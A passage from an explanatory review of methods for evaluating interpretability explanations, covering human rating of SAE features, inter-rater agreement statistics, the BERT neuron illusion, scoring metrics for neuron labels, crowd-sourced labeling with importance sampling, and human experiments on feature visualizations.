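| If some of those next tokens don't fit, whether the unit affects them less | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because a unit with full marks for its next tokens has no misfits to judge. One member of the team did all the scoring, without knowing which units were features and which were neurons. The researchers worried that polysemantic neurons can look interpretable from their top examples alone, so they divided each unit's activations into 11 equal ranges, from zero to the maximum, and drew examples from all of them. The rater scored each range separately against a single interpretation of the whole unit.

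Rating was slow, and the final sample was 412 ranges from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. Strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones did.

A slightly generous rater could not explain a gap of 12 points out of 14. But the only rater belonged to the team that trained the SAE, and the language model had a single layer. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because features are active much more rarely than neurons and an experienced rater might learn to tell them apart. The three points for confidence are questionable too, since people's confidence has been a poor guide to their accuracy in forced-choice experiments.

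How much raters can differ is clear from a blinded pilot published in May 2026. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, took 100 features from a variant of an SAE trained on the image model DINOv3. They used three methods to generate images that activate each feature, and arranged four images from one method in a grid. Four people and two AI models wrote a short description of what the images shared and scored it from 1 (no visible concept) to 4 (a very clear one). The average scores were:

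| Method | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS, the researchers' own method, first. This is fairly good evidence that its images were the clearest, because comparing methods within each rater cancels out differences in strictness. The scores themselves are much less informative. Person 3 gave almost every MACO grid the lowest possible score, while Person 1 rated MACO nearly as high as EnergyDPS. The features were the same for every method, so the scores depend on the images at least as much as on the features. The raters didn't know which method had made each grid, but they may have learned to recognize the methods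 from visible traces, such as the fine-grained noise in many MACO images.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how widely the written descriptions varied. They gave higher-scored descriptions more weight, so a rater who saw nothing in a grid had less influence on this measure. Descriptions varied least for EnergyDPS (0.2505, against 0.2643 for DiffExplainer and 0.2917 for MACO).

### How many raters, and how well they agree

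Human ratings can take a lot of time. In an experiment for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants named two hand-picked SAE features from five top images each, then marked how active they expected the features to be in different parts of ten images. The whole task took 25 minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need 1,600 hours to get through the 7,680 features in one of Colin and colleagues' SAEs.

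With a limited budget, researchers must choose between rating many units once and rating fewer units several times. Repeated ratings help with careless mistakes, but not when an image misleads everyone in the same way. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked nine Mechanical Turk workers per image whether simple concepts such as "lizard" were present, and found that about 13% of the answers were wrong. If workers make mistakes independently at that rate, a majority vote of three would be wrong 4.6% of the time, and a vote of nine only 0.3% of the time.

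Several ratings per unit also allow researchers to measure agreement. The simplest measure is the share of units on which two raters give the same answer, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if each rater gave the same proportion of each answer but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

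Suppose two raters judge 100 units, each calls 50 of them interpretable, and they agree on 80. Two people who said "yes" at random half the time would agree on 50 units on average, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60. Now suppose each rater calls 80 units interpretable, and they again agree on 80. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. Kappa is lower in the second case because raters who both say "yes" most of the time would agree more often by chance.

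When nearly all the answers are the same, kappa can be very low even though the raters rarely disagree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study outside interpretability, scientists judged whether 568 points made by human peer reviewers were correct. Pairs of judges agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was 0.12. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.81 on the same answers. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and some idea of how common each answer was.

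For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. In the quadratic version, the penalty grows with the square of the difference between the two ratings, so a 2 against a 5 counts nine times as much as a 4 against a 5.

Liu, Li and colleagues (*From Input to Output*, September 2026) built an AI agent that explains how the inputs that activate an SAE feature relate to the feature's effect on the model's output. For example, a feature might be active on words about cats and make words such as "cute" more likely. Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated 40 of the agent's explanations for plausibility on a five-point scale, without seeing the system's scores or each other's. Their weighted kappa was 0.841. When ratings of 4 or 5 counted as a pass, they agreed on 37 of the 40 explanations, with an ordinary kappa of 0.826.

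The raters also had to say whether the input and output sides of each feature expressed the same concept ("Equivalent"), different but connected concepts ("Shift") or unconnected ones ("Break"). They agreed on this only 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.576, so two experts could agree that an explanation was plausible and still disagree about what kind of relation it described. This matters because one of the main findings of Liu and colleagues depends on the distinction that the human raters found harder. They report that 70.7% of the features they could explain well on both sides were not "Equivalent", based on classifications made by an AI model.

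The high agreement on plausibility is also partly due to the sample. Liu and colleagues deliberately included explanations with low, middling and high scores from their system. Raters agree more easily when some explanations are obviously good and others obviously bad than when most are similar in quality.

### One neuron, four datasets

Raters can agree closely and still be wrong about a unit. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They recorded the 768 neurons of its final layer at the marker BERT puts at the start of each input, where the activations are commonly used to summarize the whole sentence, and looked for the sentences that activated each neuron most.

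Neuron 221's top examples suggested a clear label in each of three datasets, but the three labels were unrelated. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the neuron was most active on questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, its top examples were about historical events and began with a date. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

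To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, which brought the total to 624,712 sentences. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences, with all ten from the same dataset, and decided whether each set contained a pattern, which could be a shared topic or phrase, or even a similar length. Some sets contained the top examples for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons, others the top examples for one of 33 random mixtures of neurons, and 29 contained random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or random.

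| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random mixtures of neurons | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in the top examples were real in the sense that random sentences seldom had them. They also covered more of the ten sentences, 6.8 on average compared with 5.1 for random sentences. But they changed from one dataset to the next. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets, after merging descriptions that meant the same thing. That figure is only a rough guide, because an annotator could report more than one pattern for the same ten sentences.

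Random mixtures produced patterns as often as single neurons did, much as the 2013 study of image networks had found. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT producing similar activations for sentences on similar subjects. If we treat a sentence's 768 activations as the coordinates of a point, the top examples for a neuron, or for any mixture, are the points farthest out in one direction. Those points are often close together, so the sentences tend to share a subject even if the direction itself has no meaning.

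The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, and a simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. The farthest cluster of Quora questions therefore has a different subject from the farthest cluster of sentences in novels. A few unusual sentences appear repeatedly among the top examples. The most isolated 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of the top-ten places for that dataset, but the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the unusual sentences.

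Some neurons did track something consistently. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked 915 common tokens against every neuron. In about 1.6% of the pairings, far more than chance would produce, the token's frequency rose steadily with activation in all four datasets or fell steadily in all four. Such trends are hard to see in a neuron's ten top-activating sentences, which have many other things in common.

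The annotators' own habits also contributed. One reported 0.56 patterns per set of sentences, while another reported 1.6. Comparing raters can reveal this kind of error, because an overeager annotator will disagree with a cautious one.

Agreement between annotators can't reveal the error about neuron 221. Two people who read its top Quora questions and both write "the meaning of songs" have described those questions correctly. They are wrong only if they treat the description as true of the neuron in general, and because they have seen the same evidence, they are wrong in the same way. In the sets from neurons, the annotators gave the same verdict 92% of the time. If the two disagreements went one each way, kappa would be about 0.70, which would normally count as reassuring. Adding a hundred annotators who read the same sentences would have made the label look more secure without exposing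 the error.

If one annotator had read the Quora questions and the other the novels, their disagreement would have exposed the error. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. Their evidence comes from one model and mostly from one layer, though they informally checked two earlier layers and the same problem seemed to occur there.

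## Testing a label on all inputs, not only the strongest

People misinterpreted neuron 221 partly because they saw only the sentences that activated it most. Oikarinen and colleagues make this point in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* and show that checking a label against top examples measures only recall. Suppose a unit labeled "animal" is active only on dogs and cats. Every top example shows an animal, so raters approve the label however many examples they see. They never see the pictures that would refute it, such as bears and flamingos, which leave the unit inactive.

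### Two lists of numbers

Oikarinen and colleagues found that nearly every published way of scoring a label compares two lists. The first, a, gives the unit's activation on each image in a dataset. The second, c, gives the probability that each image fits the label. The values in c can come from existing annotations, a model, or raters. With raters, each value might be the share who said yes. The lists can also have one entry per pixel or token instead of per image.

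Many scores first turn both lists into zeros and ones, for example by counting the top 5% of activations as 1. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written a·c, then counts the images that both activate the unit and fit the label. If Σa is the number of images that activate the unit and Σc the number that fit the label, then

recall = a·c / Σa

precision = a·c / Σc

IoU = a·c / (Σa + Σc − a·c)

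The formula for recall uses the values of c only where a is 1, so measuring recall doesn't require labeling the other images.

Other scores use the full range of activations. The mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on images that fit the label minus its average on those that don't. Pearson correlation is

correlation = average of (a − mean of a)(c − mean of c) / (SD of a × SD of c)

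where SD is the standard deviation. It is 1 if the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat. The correlations in the last column follow from these pictures.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
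| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". IoU and correlation are both highest for "pet", the right label. Correlation is undefined for "animal" because a label that fits every picture can't predict any difference between them.

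### Spoiling a correct label

To find out which scores can be trusted, Oikarinen and colleagues made correct labels, or the best available ones, worse in two ways. The missing labels test takes a random half of the inputs marked as fitting the label and marks them as not fitting, as if the label were too narrow. The extra labels test marks random other inputs as fitting until the number marked has doubled, as if the label were too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. The researchers required it to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units.

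They tested 18 scores on units from vision and language models and on idealized units that match a concept perfectly. The table lists some of these scores and gives the share of real units for which each one fell.

| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
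| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five scores passed every test: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall over all possible cut-offs. Precision fell for about half the units in the first test. Removing labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so it is as likely to rise as to fall.

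Accuracy, the share of images on which a and c agree, shows the usual problem, which is that a wrong label can score almost as high as a correct one when the unit is rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 photographs, the only 10 that show poodles. The label "poodle" has an accuracy of 100%. A label that fits only five of the poodle photographs is wrong about the other five, so its accuracy is 99.95%. A label that fits all 10 and ten other photographs gets 99.9%. But "unicorn", which fits none of the photographs, also gets 99.9%, because it is wrong only about the 10 on which the unit is active. The IoU of these four labels, in order, is 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

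If the unit were active on a tenth of the photographs, removing half the labels would lower accuracy by five percentage points, which is easy to notice. In the idealized tests, most of the scores that failed worked well for common concepts but not for rare ones. SAE features normally activate on few inputs. In the SAEs of Colin and colleagues, the average feature is active on about 0.5% of image patches.

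Random additions and deletions only roughly imitate real mistakes, which tend to involve related concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier using broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and the same scores passed.

### Scores that researchers still use

CoSy's main score is the chance that a generated picture of the concept activates the unit more than an ordinary photograph does. This score fails the missing labels test. For the poodle unit, a label that fits only five of the ten poodles would score 0.99975, with ties counted as half. A score that changes so little when labels are missing is useful with generated pictures, because the ordinary photographs serve as examples without the concept, but nobody has checked them and some may contain it. For the same reason, the score can't detect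 a label that is too narrow.

One remedy is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combine the two into F1. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this for language models in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, asking whether a neuron is active on all the texts that fit its label and only on those. Newer work on vision has been slow to adopt this approach. *LINE* (2026) introduces a labelling method and evaluates it with CoSy's score and the mean activation difference, both of which fail the missing labels test. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports a correlation as well.

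Even a good scoring method can fail on a badly chosen sample. Studies of language models often calculate correlation on a mixture of top examples and random inputs, which matters for simulation scoring. Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 of each. If a label wrongly fits ten photographs out of 10,000, there is only about a 2.5% chance that any of them will be among the 25 random ones, so the sample will usually contain no evidence that the label is too broad.

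Passing the two tests doesn't guarantee that a score is good, so the researchers also checked how reliably each score ranked correct pairings of units and labels above incorrect ones. They used units with known concepts, mostly in output layers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. Cosine similarity did almost as well as correlation, but in one network it fell from about 0.9 to below 0.05 when the researchers added 1 to every activation. The next layer could cancel out this change, so a label's score shouldn't depend on it. Correlation stays the same because it subtracts the mean first. The ranking could differ for other layers, since output units may not be typical.

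A reliable score also needs enough images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a score measured on a random sample can be from its true value. For accuracy on n images, the error is at most

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, that is 0.014. The formula for IoU is similar, but n counts only the images that activate the unit or fit the label. If there are 20 of those, the limit is 0.30, too loose to tell a good label from a mediocre one. These are worst-case limits and typical errors are smaller, but Yan and colleagues also found in simulations that accuracy settled down fastest. The score that is easiest to measure precisely is one that can hardly tell "poodle" from "unicorn".

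### The cost of asking people

Earlier human studies measured only recall or something close to it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues set out to measure correlation instead, across all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The activations are easy to compute, but the list c requires people to judge every image.

Mechanical Turk workers saw a label and 15 images, and selected the ones that fit the label. Each task cost 6 cents including fees, or 0.4 cents per image. Having three workers judge 50,000 images would cost 50,000 × 3 × $0.004 = $600 per label. Comparing five labelling methods on 200 units would cost $600,000.

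Mistakes are also a serious problem when the concept is rare. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. If a label fits only one class and workers are wrong 13% of the time, a single worker would correctly select about 44 of the 50 images and wrongly select about 6,500 others.

### Choosing which images to show

Judging a random sample would take less work than judging every image, but a sample of 180 would have an 84% chance of containing none of the 50 images that fit the label. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use importance sampling, which picks the images that most affect the estimate more often, then corrects for the oversampling.

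Correlation is an average with one term for each image, and most terms are close to zero. Ideally, an image's chance of selection would be proportional to the absolute value of its term. Calculating this requires c, which the study is trying to find out, so the researchers use estimates from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that scores how well a phrase fits an image. Images that strongly activate the unit and seem to fit the label are likely to be selected. So are images that seem to fit a rare label but don't activate the unit, which a check on top examples would never include.

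Weighting corrects for the uneven selection of images. If an image is 100 times as likely to be selected as it would be in a random sample, its term counts for one hundredth as much. The top-and-random samples that fail the extra labels test are not weighted this way. With the weights, SigLIP's mistakes make the estimate noisier but don't push it consistently up or down, provided every image has some chance of selection. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) ensure this in the revised study, *Beyond Top Activations*, by giving random selection a 20% share in the sampling.

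In the 2025 tests, importance sampling matched the accuracy of random sampling with about 30 times fewer images. The 2026 version reports about 13 times fewer.

### Combining the votes

Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an image fits the label, given the votes of three workers. The usual method, a majority vote, doesn't account for how rare the concept is. The calculation needs an error rate and a prior, which is the probability that the image fits before anyone has voted. In the 2025 version, the error rate was 0.13 and the prior was 0.01.

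Suppose three workers, each independently right 87% of the time, judge 10,000 images, of which 100 fit the label. All three will say yes to about 66 of the images that fit (100 × 0.87³) and about 22 of those that don't (9,900 × 0.13³). An image with three yes votes therefore has about a 75% chance (66/88) of fitting the label.

Exactly two of the three will say yes to about 30 images that fit (100 × 3 × 0.87² × 0.13) and to about 437 that don't (9,900 × 3 × 0.13² × 0.87). The probability that an image with two yes votes fits is therefore only 30/467, or about 0.06. A majority vote would still record a 1 for that image, just as it would if all three said yes.

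The revised study tested workers on ten units instead of five, with 600 images each, and estimated their error rate at 23%. It also raised the prior to 0.05. With these figures, three yes votes give a probability of 0.66 and two give 0.15.

The calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently and at the same rate on every image, but some images are harder than others. *Beyond Top Activations* tried a version in which the error rate varied between images. This version did slightly worse, perhaps because even nine votes are too few to estimate the difficulty of one image.

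In the 2025 tests, using the same prior for every image brought little benefit over a majority vote. Using SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about five. The 2026 version reports that Bayesian pooling cuts the number by a factor of about three, or about 40 when combined with importance sampling.

### Five labelling methods compared

The final study covered 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two ImageNet models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. For each neuron, the researchers tested one label from each of five methods. Three workers judged 180 images per label, and testing all 1,000 labels cost $2,160.

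CLIP-Dissect was one of the methods. INVERT chooses from the names of ImageNet classes and broader categories. Describe-and-Dissect uses a language model to write a description from the top examples. MAIA is an AI agent that can also generate and edit images to test its ideas. Linear Explanations looks for labels that predict a unit's activations across their whole range. It normally combines several concepts, but here the researchers restricted it to one. The scores are average correlations:

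| Method | ResNet-50, same prior for all images | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, same prior for all images | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

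Linear Explanations came first in every column. The researchers think this is because the other methods concentrate on the strongest activations. They think this also explains the poor results of the two methods based on language models, whose labels were often too specific. These two methods were also inconsistent. MAIA, for example, sometimes produced the best label for a neuron and sometimes wrote "Undetermined Selectivity".

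Most of the scores are low. A correlation of 0.2 means the label accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a unit's activations. Mistakes by the workers probably lowered the scores, but many neurons were also hard to describe with one label. One ResNet-50 neuron, for example, was active on both trains and invertebrates. A few ViT-B-16 neurons scored above 0.5, including one that seemed to be active only on mountain goats and ibex.

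### How much depends on SigLIP

The researchers used SigLIP to choose the five methods from a longer list, to select images and, in two columns of the table, to supply the prior. Linear Explanations, which Oikarinen and Weng had developed earlier, also used SigLIP to find its labels. A consistent error in SigLIP could therefore produce a wrong label and then help that label score highly.

The prior is the most worrying of these uses because it can outweigh the votes of three people who agree. If SigLIP gives an image a probability of 0.001, three yes votes out of three raise it only to 0.23 with an error rate of 13%, and to 0.04 with an error rate of 23%.

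With the same prior for all images, Linear Explanations leads CLIP-Dissect by only 0.008 on ViT-B-16, down from 0.088, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.43). On ResNet-50 the lead is 0.024, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The results with either prior support the claim that Linear Explanations beats the other three methods, but the evidence that it beats CLIP-Dissect depends on the SigLIP prior.

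Using a newer model, SigLIP 2, for the prior left the ranking of average scores unchanged. This is only weak evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of model, because the two models are closely related and may make the same errors.

Using SigLIP to select images seems less risky, because a poor model removes the advantage of importance sampling but doesn't make it worse than random sampling. The researchers grouped 2,048 neurons by how well SigLIP could detect the concept in each neuron's label, then measured the error in the correlation estimated from 180 images. Where SigLIP was nearly perfect, the average error was 9% with importance sampling and 68% with random sampling. Where SigLIP did little better than chance, both errors were about 27%.

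In a test on ImageNet categories, SigLIP's estimates alone were about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label pooled without SigLIP. The final study collected only 540 ratings per label, which raises the question of whether the workers were needed. But the researchers had chosen categories with little ambiguity, which SigLIP probably recognizes well. Its advantage might disappear for labels such as "objects that are in pairs".

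Simple labels also have an advantage because workers without specialist knowledge may misjudge technical ones. The workers' agreement in the final study was low, with a kappa of 0.27 on ResNet-50 and 0.19 on ViT-B-16, using a version of kappa for more than two raters. Vague labels caused some of the disagreement. On the ten test units, which had clear labels, the workers reached 0.40, while three of the researchers reached 0.77 on a sample of the same images.

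## Do feature visualizations help people predict a unit?

Researchers can also explain a unit with a picture instead of a label. A feature visualization is a synthetic image optimized to activate one unit as strongly as possible. Advocates hoped these images would show what activates the unit, which is hard to tell from a photograph because it contains many other things. Since 2020, researchers have tested this by showing people feature visualizations and asking them to predict how the unit responds to new photographs.

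### How to make one

Most of these tests used the method from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017). It starts with an image of random noise, runs it through a trained network, and computes the gradient, which is how much the unit's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the process with the new image. This procedure, called gradient ascent, changes only the image and leaves the network fixed. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps for most of their images.

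Without further restrictions, the result is usually a mess of fine-grained patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't look like anything. Researchers therefore add regularizers, which push the image towards something more natural. The simplest kind is a penalty. The algorithm looks for the image x with the highest value of

a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For example, R might add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages grain but also discourages real edges.

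Olah and colleagues mainly used two other methods. Before each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees, so a pattern could build up only if it still activated the unit after small changes. They also represented the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjusted the waves instead of the pixels, which limited the finest waves. A more drastic option is to search only among images that a generator trained on photographs can produce. These images look the most realistic, but it's hard to tell which parts reflect the unit and which the generator.

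The photographs that activate a unit most don't show which of their contents it responds to, because things in photographs appear together. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, its top examples will also contain noses, fur and collars. Gradient ascent starts from noise, so in principle it adds only what raises the activation. Olah and colleagues therefore argued that it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes".

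Olah and colleagues knew that a single image could mislead. One unit's visualization had two eyes and edges that curved downwards, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several images at once and rewarded them for being different, some had no eyes, and fur seemed a better explanation. Photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. They wrote that feature visualization would never be completely satisfactory by itself.

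Regularizers weaken the causal argument, because anything that makes the image more natural can also bring back the correlations that gradient ascent was supposed to remove. Olah and colleagues describe a spectrum from unrestricted optimization to ordinary photographs. Their own method is somewhere in the middle, and experiments are needed to determine whether it combines the strengths or the weaknesses of both.

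### Photographs do better

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first such experiment to test units inside a network, not just its final outputs. They used Inception V1, the image classifier Olah and colleagues had studied, and treated each channel as a unit.

One side of the screen showed nine reference images that activate the unit strongly, and the other showed nine that activate it as little as possible. Two new photographs, taken from opposite extremes of a ranking of 50,000, appeared in the middle. Participants chose the one they thought activated the unit strongly and said how confident they were. They had no time limit and learned the right answer after each trial. The reference images were synthetic in some blocks and photographs in others, and some blocks had no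 reference images.

The first experiment covered 45 units and had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With synthetic images, they were right 82% of the time, so the visualizations helped. But with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had intended as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average.

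The second experiment had 23 participants (10 experts and 13 non-experts) and used 80 units. It varied how many reference images people saw.

| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment: nine most and nine least activating | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment: nine most and nine least activating | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment: only one, strongly activating | 65% | 73% |

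People scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images every time. With 18 reference images, the gap was 10 points in one experiment and 19 in the other. Nearly all of that difference comes from lower scores with synthetic images in the experiment with the larger gap. The experiments used different people and different samples of units, so it's hard to say why those scores were lower.

Experts did not do significantly better than other people (p = 0.44), although with groups this small a modest advantage could have gone unnoticed. Borowski and colleagues also checked whether published visualizations make units seem easier to interpret than they usually are. Nine of the 45 units in the first experiment were hand-picked because their visualizations looked easy to interpret. People scored slightly, but not significantly, higher on these than on random units.

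Participants' impressions of the synthetic images varied widely. Before the experiments, they rated how intuitively the images for three units explained photographs that activate those units, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was close to neutral, even though Borowski and colleagues had chosen the units from Olah and colleagues' examples of interpretable units. A few participants said the synthetic images were exhausting to make sense of.

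All these scores are close to the best that people could do, because the two photographs differed as much as possible in how strongly they activated the unit. Photographs with similar activations would be harder to tell apart. Three participants said that the least activating images had been important to their decisions, and Colin and colleagues later showed that people could use such images to score above 50% by elimination. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel still used much the same task in 2023 to compare nine image models.

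One could object that photographs had an unfair advantage, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how units behave on natural images, so a test should measure that. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether visualizations reveal causes. People can do well on the task by learning correlations, which are common in photographs. Suppose again that a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Someone who has seen nine photographs of dogs will correctly pick the new photograph with a dog in it, without knowing that the eyes matter.

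### Covering part of a photograph

After several reviewers and audience members commented on this, the same team designed a second test, described in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They started with one photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of it with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square, trying every position to find where the square reduced the activation most and least. Participants saw both versions and chose the one that activated the unit more. If the photograph shows a dog, both versions show the same dog, so recognizing that the unit has something to do with dogs is no longer enough to choose correctly.

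The experiment involved 323 workers on Mechanical Turk. The main analysis used five groups of 50 who had passed checks on attention and effort. Each person answered 18 main trials on units from nine layers of Inception V1. Four groups had nine strongly activating reference images on the screen. One of these groups saw synthetic images, another saw photographs, and a third saw five photographs and four synthetic images. The fourth saw photographs in which everything was blurred except the patch that mattered most for the unit's activation. The fifth group saw no reference images.

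People were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with photographs, mixed images or blurred photographs, and 60% with no reference images. If the synthetic images made the answer clear on some trials and had no effect on the others, they made it clear on only about one trial in six.

It may seem odd that people with no information about the unit could score 60%. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for an explanation by working out how well several simple rules would do:

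- The centre rule assumes that important things are in the middle of a photograph, so it picks the version with the square farther from the centre.
- The object rule picks the version in which the square hides less of the main object. Three of the researchers made these judgments by eye, and where they had little confidence, in 58 of the 180 pairs, they substituted random choices.
- The saliency rule uses a model that predicts where people look, and picks the version in which the square hides the less eye-catching area.
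- The variance rule picks the version in which the square covers the plainer area, such as blue sky.

The object and variance rules were each right 63% of the time and the other two did less well, but none of the four uses any information about the unit. People who had studied nine visualizations did only four percentage points better than the variance rule, which assumes that covering a uniform area, such as sky, doesn't lower the unit's activation. Zimmermann and colleagues also compared individual answers, leaving out the object rule because it involved so many random choices. Of the other three rules, people's choices agreed most with the saliency rule, though no kappa in the comparison was above 0.40.

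Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. The study's two first authors took the test on every set of images and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. The team also repeated part of the 2020 experiment on Mechanical Turk, and photographs again helped people more than synthetic images did.

The tie is evidence against the claim that visualizations isolate causes. In the 2020 task, people may have done better with photographs only because photographs share correlations with the test images. Covering part of a single photograph removes most of that advantage, so people should have scored higher with synthetic images if those images show what matters to the unit. With margins of error of 3 to 5 points on each score, a small advantage for synthetic images could still exist, but it would be much smaller than expected from a method that separates causes from correlations.

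However, the test can't always distinguish a unit that responds to eyes from one that responds to faces, because a square of fixed size can't cover just an eye if the eye is small. People did well on a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but on most units they scored close to 50% or just above it. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

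### A newer method and a changed task

Both experiments tested one method on one fairly old network. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, argue that Olah and colleagues' method breaks down on newer networks, where fine-grained patterns swamp the image however much one shifts and rotates it. Their alternative, MACO, also treats the image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is how strong it is, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average in natural photographs and optimizes only the phases. If r stands for the fixed magnitudes and φ for the phases, the image is

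x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves together. Gradient ascent changes φ to raise the activation. Fine waves can never become stronger than they typically are in photographs, so there is no need for a penalty. Fel and colleagues chose to optimize phase because people recognize objects mainly by phase, not by magnitude. They also made a version with a mask that fades out areas the optimization hardly changed.

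Fel and colleagues tested MACO on people with a variant of the covered-photograph task. The networks were VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT, a vision transformer, and all the units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a class such as "peacock", "broccoli" or "cowboy boot". The original task was far too easy for these units. In a pilot with 42 people, even those who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time. The least harmful square was often on the background, and people could guess that hiding the grass matters less than hiding the peacock. The researchers therefore moved that square onto a different object in the photograph or a different part of the same object.

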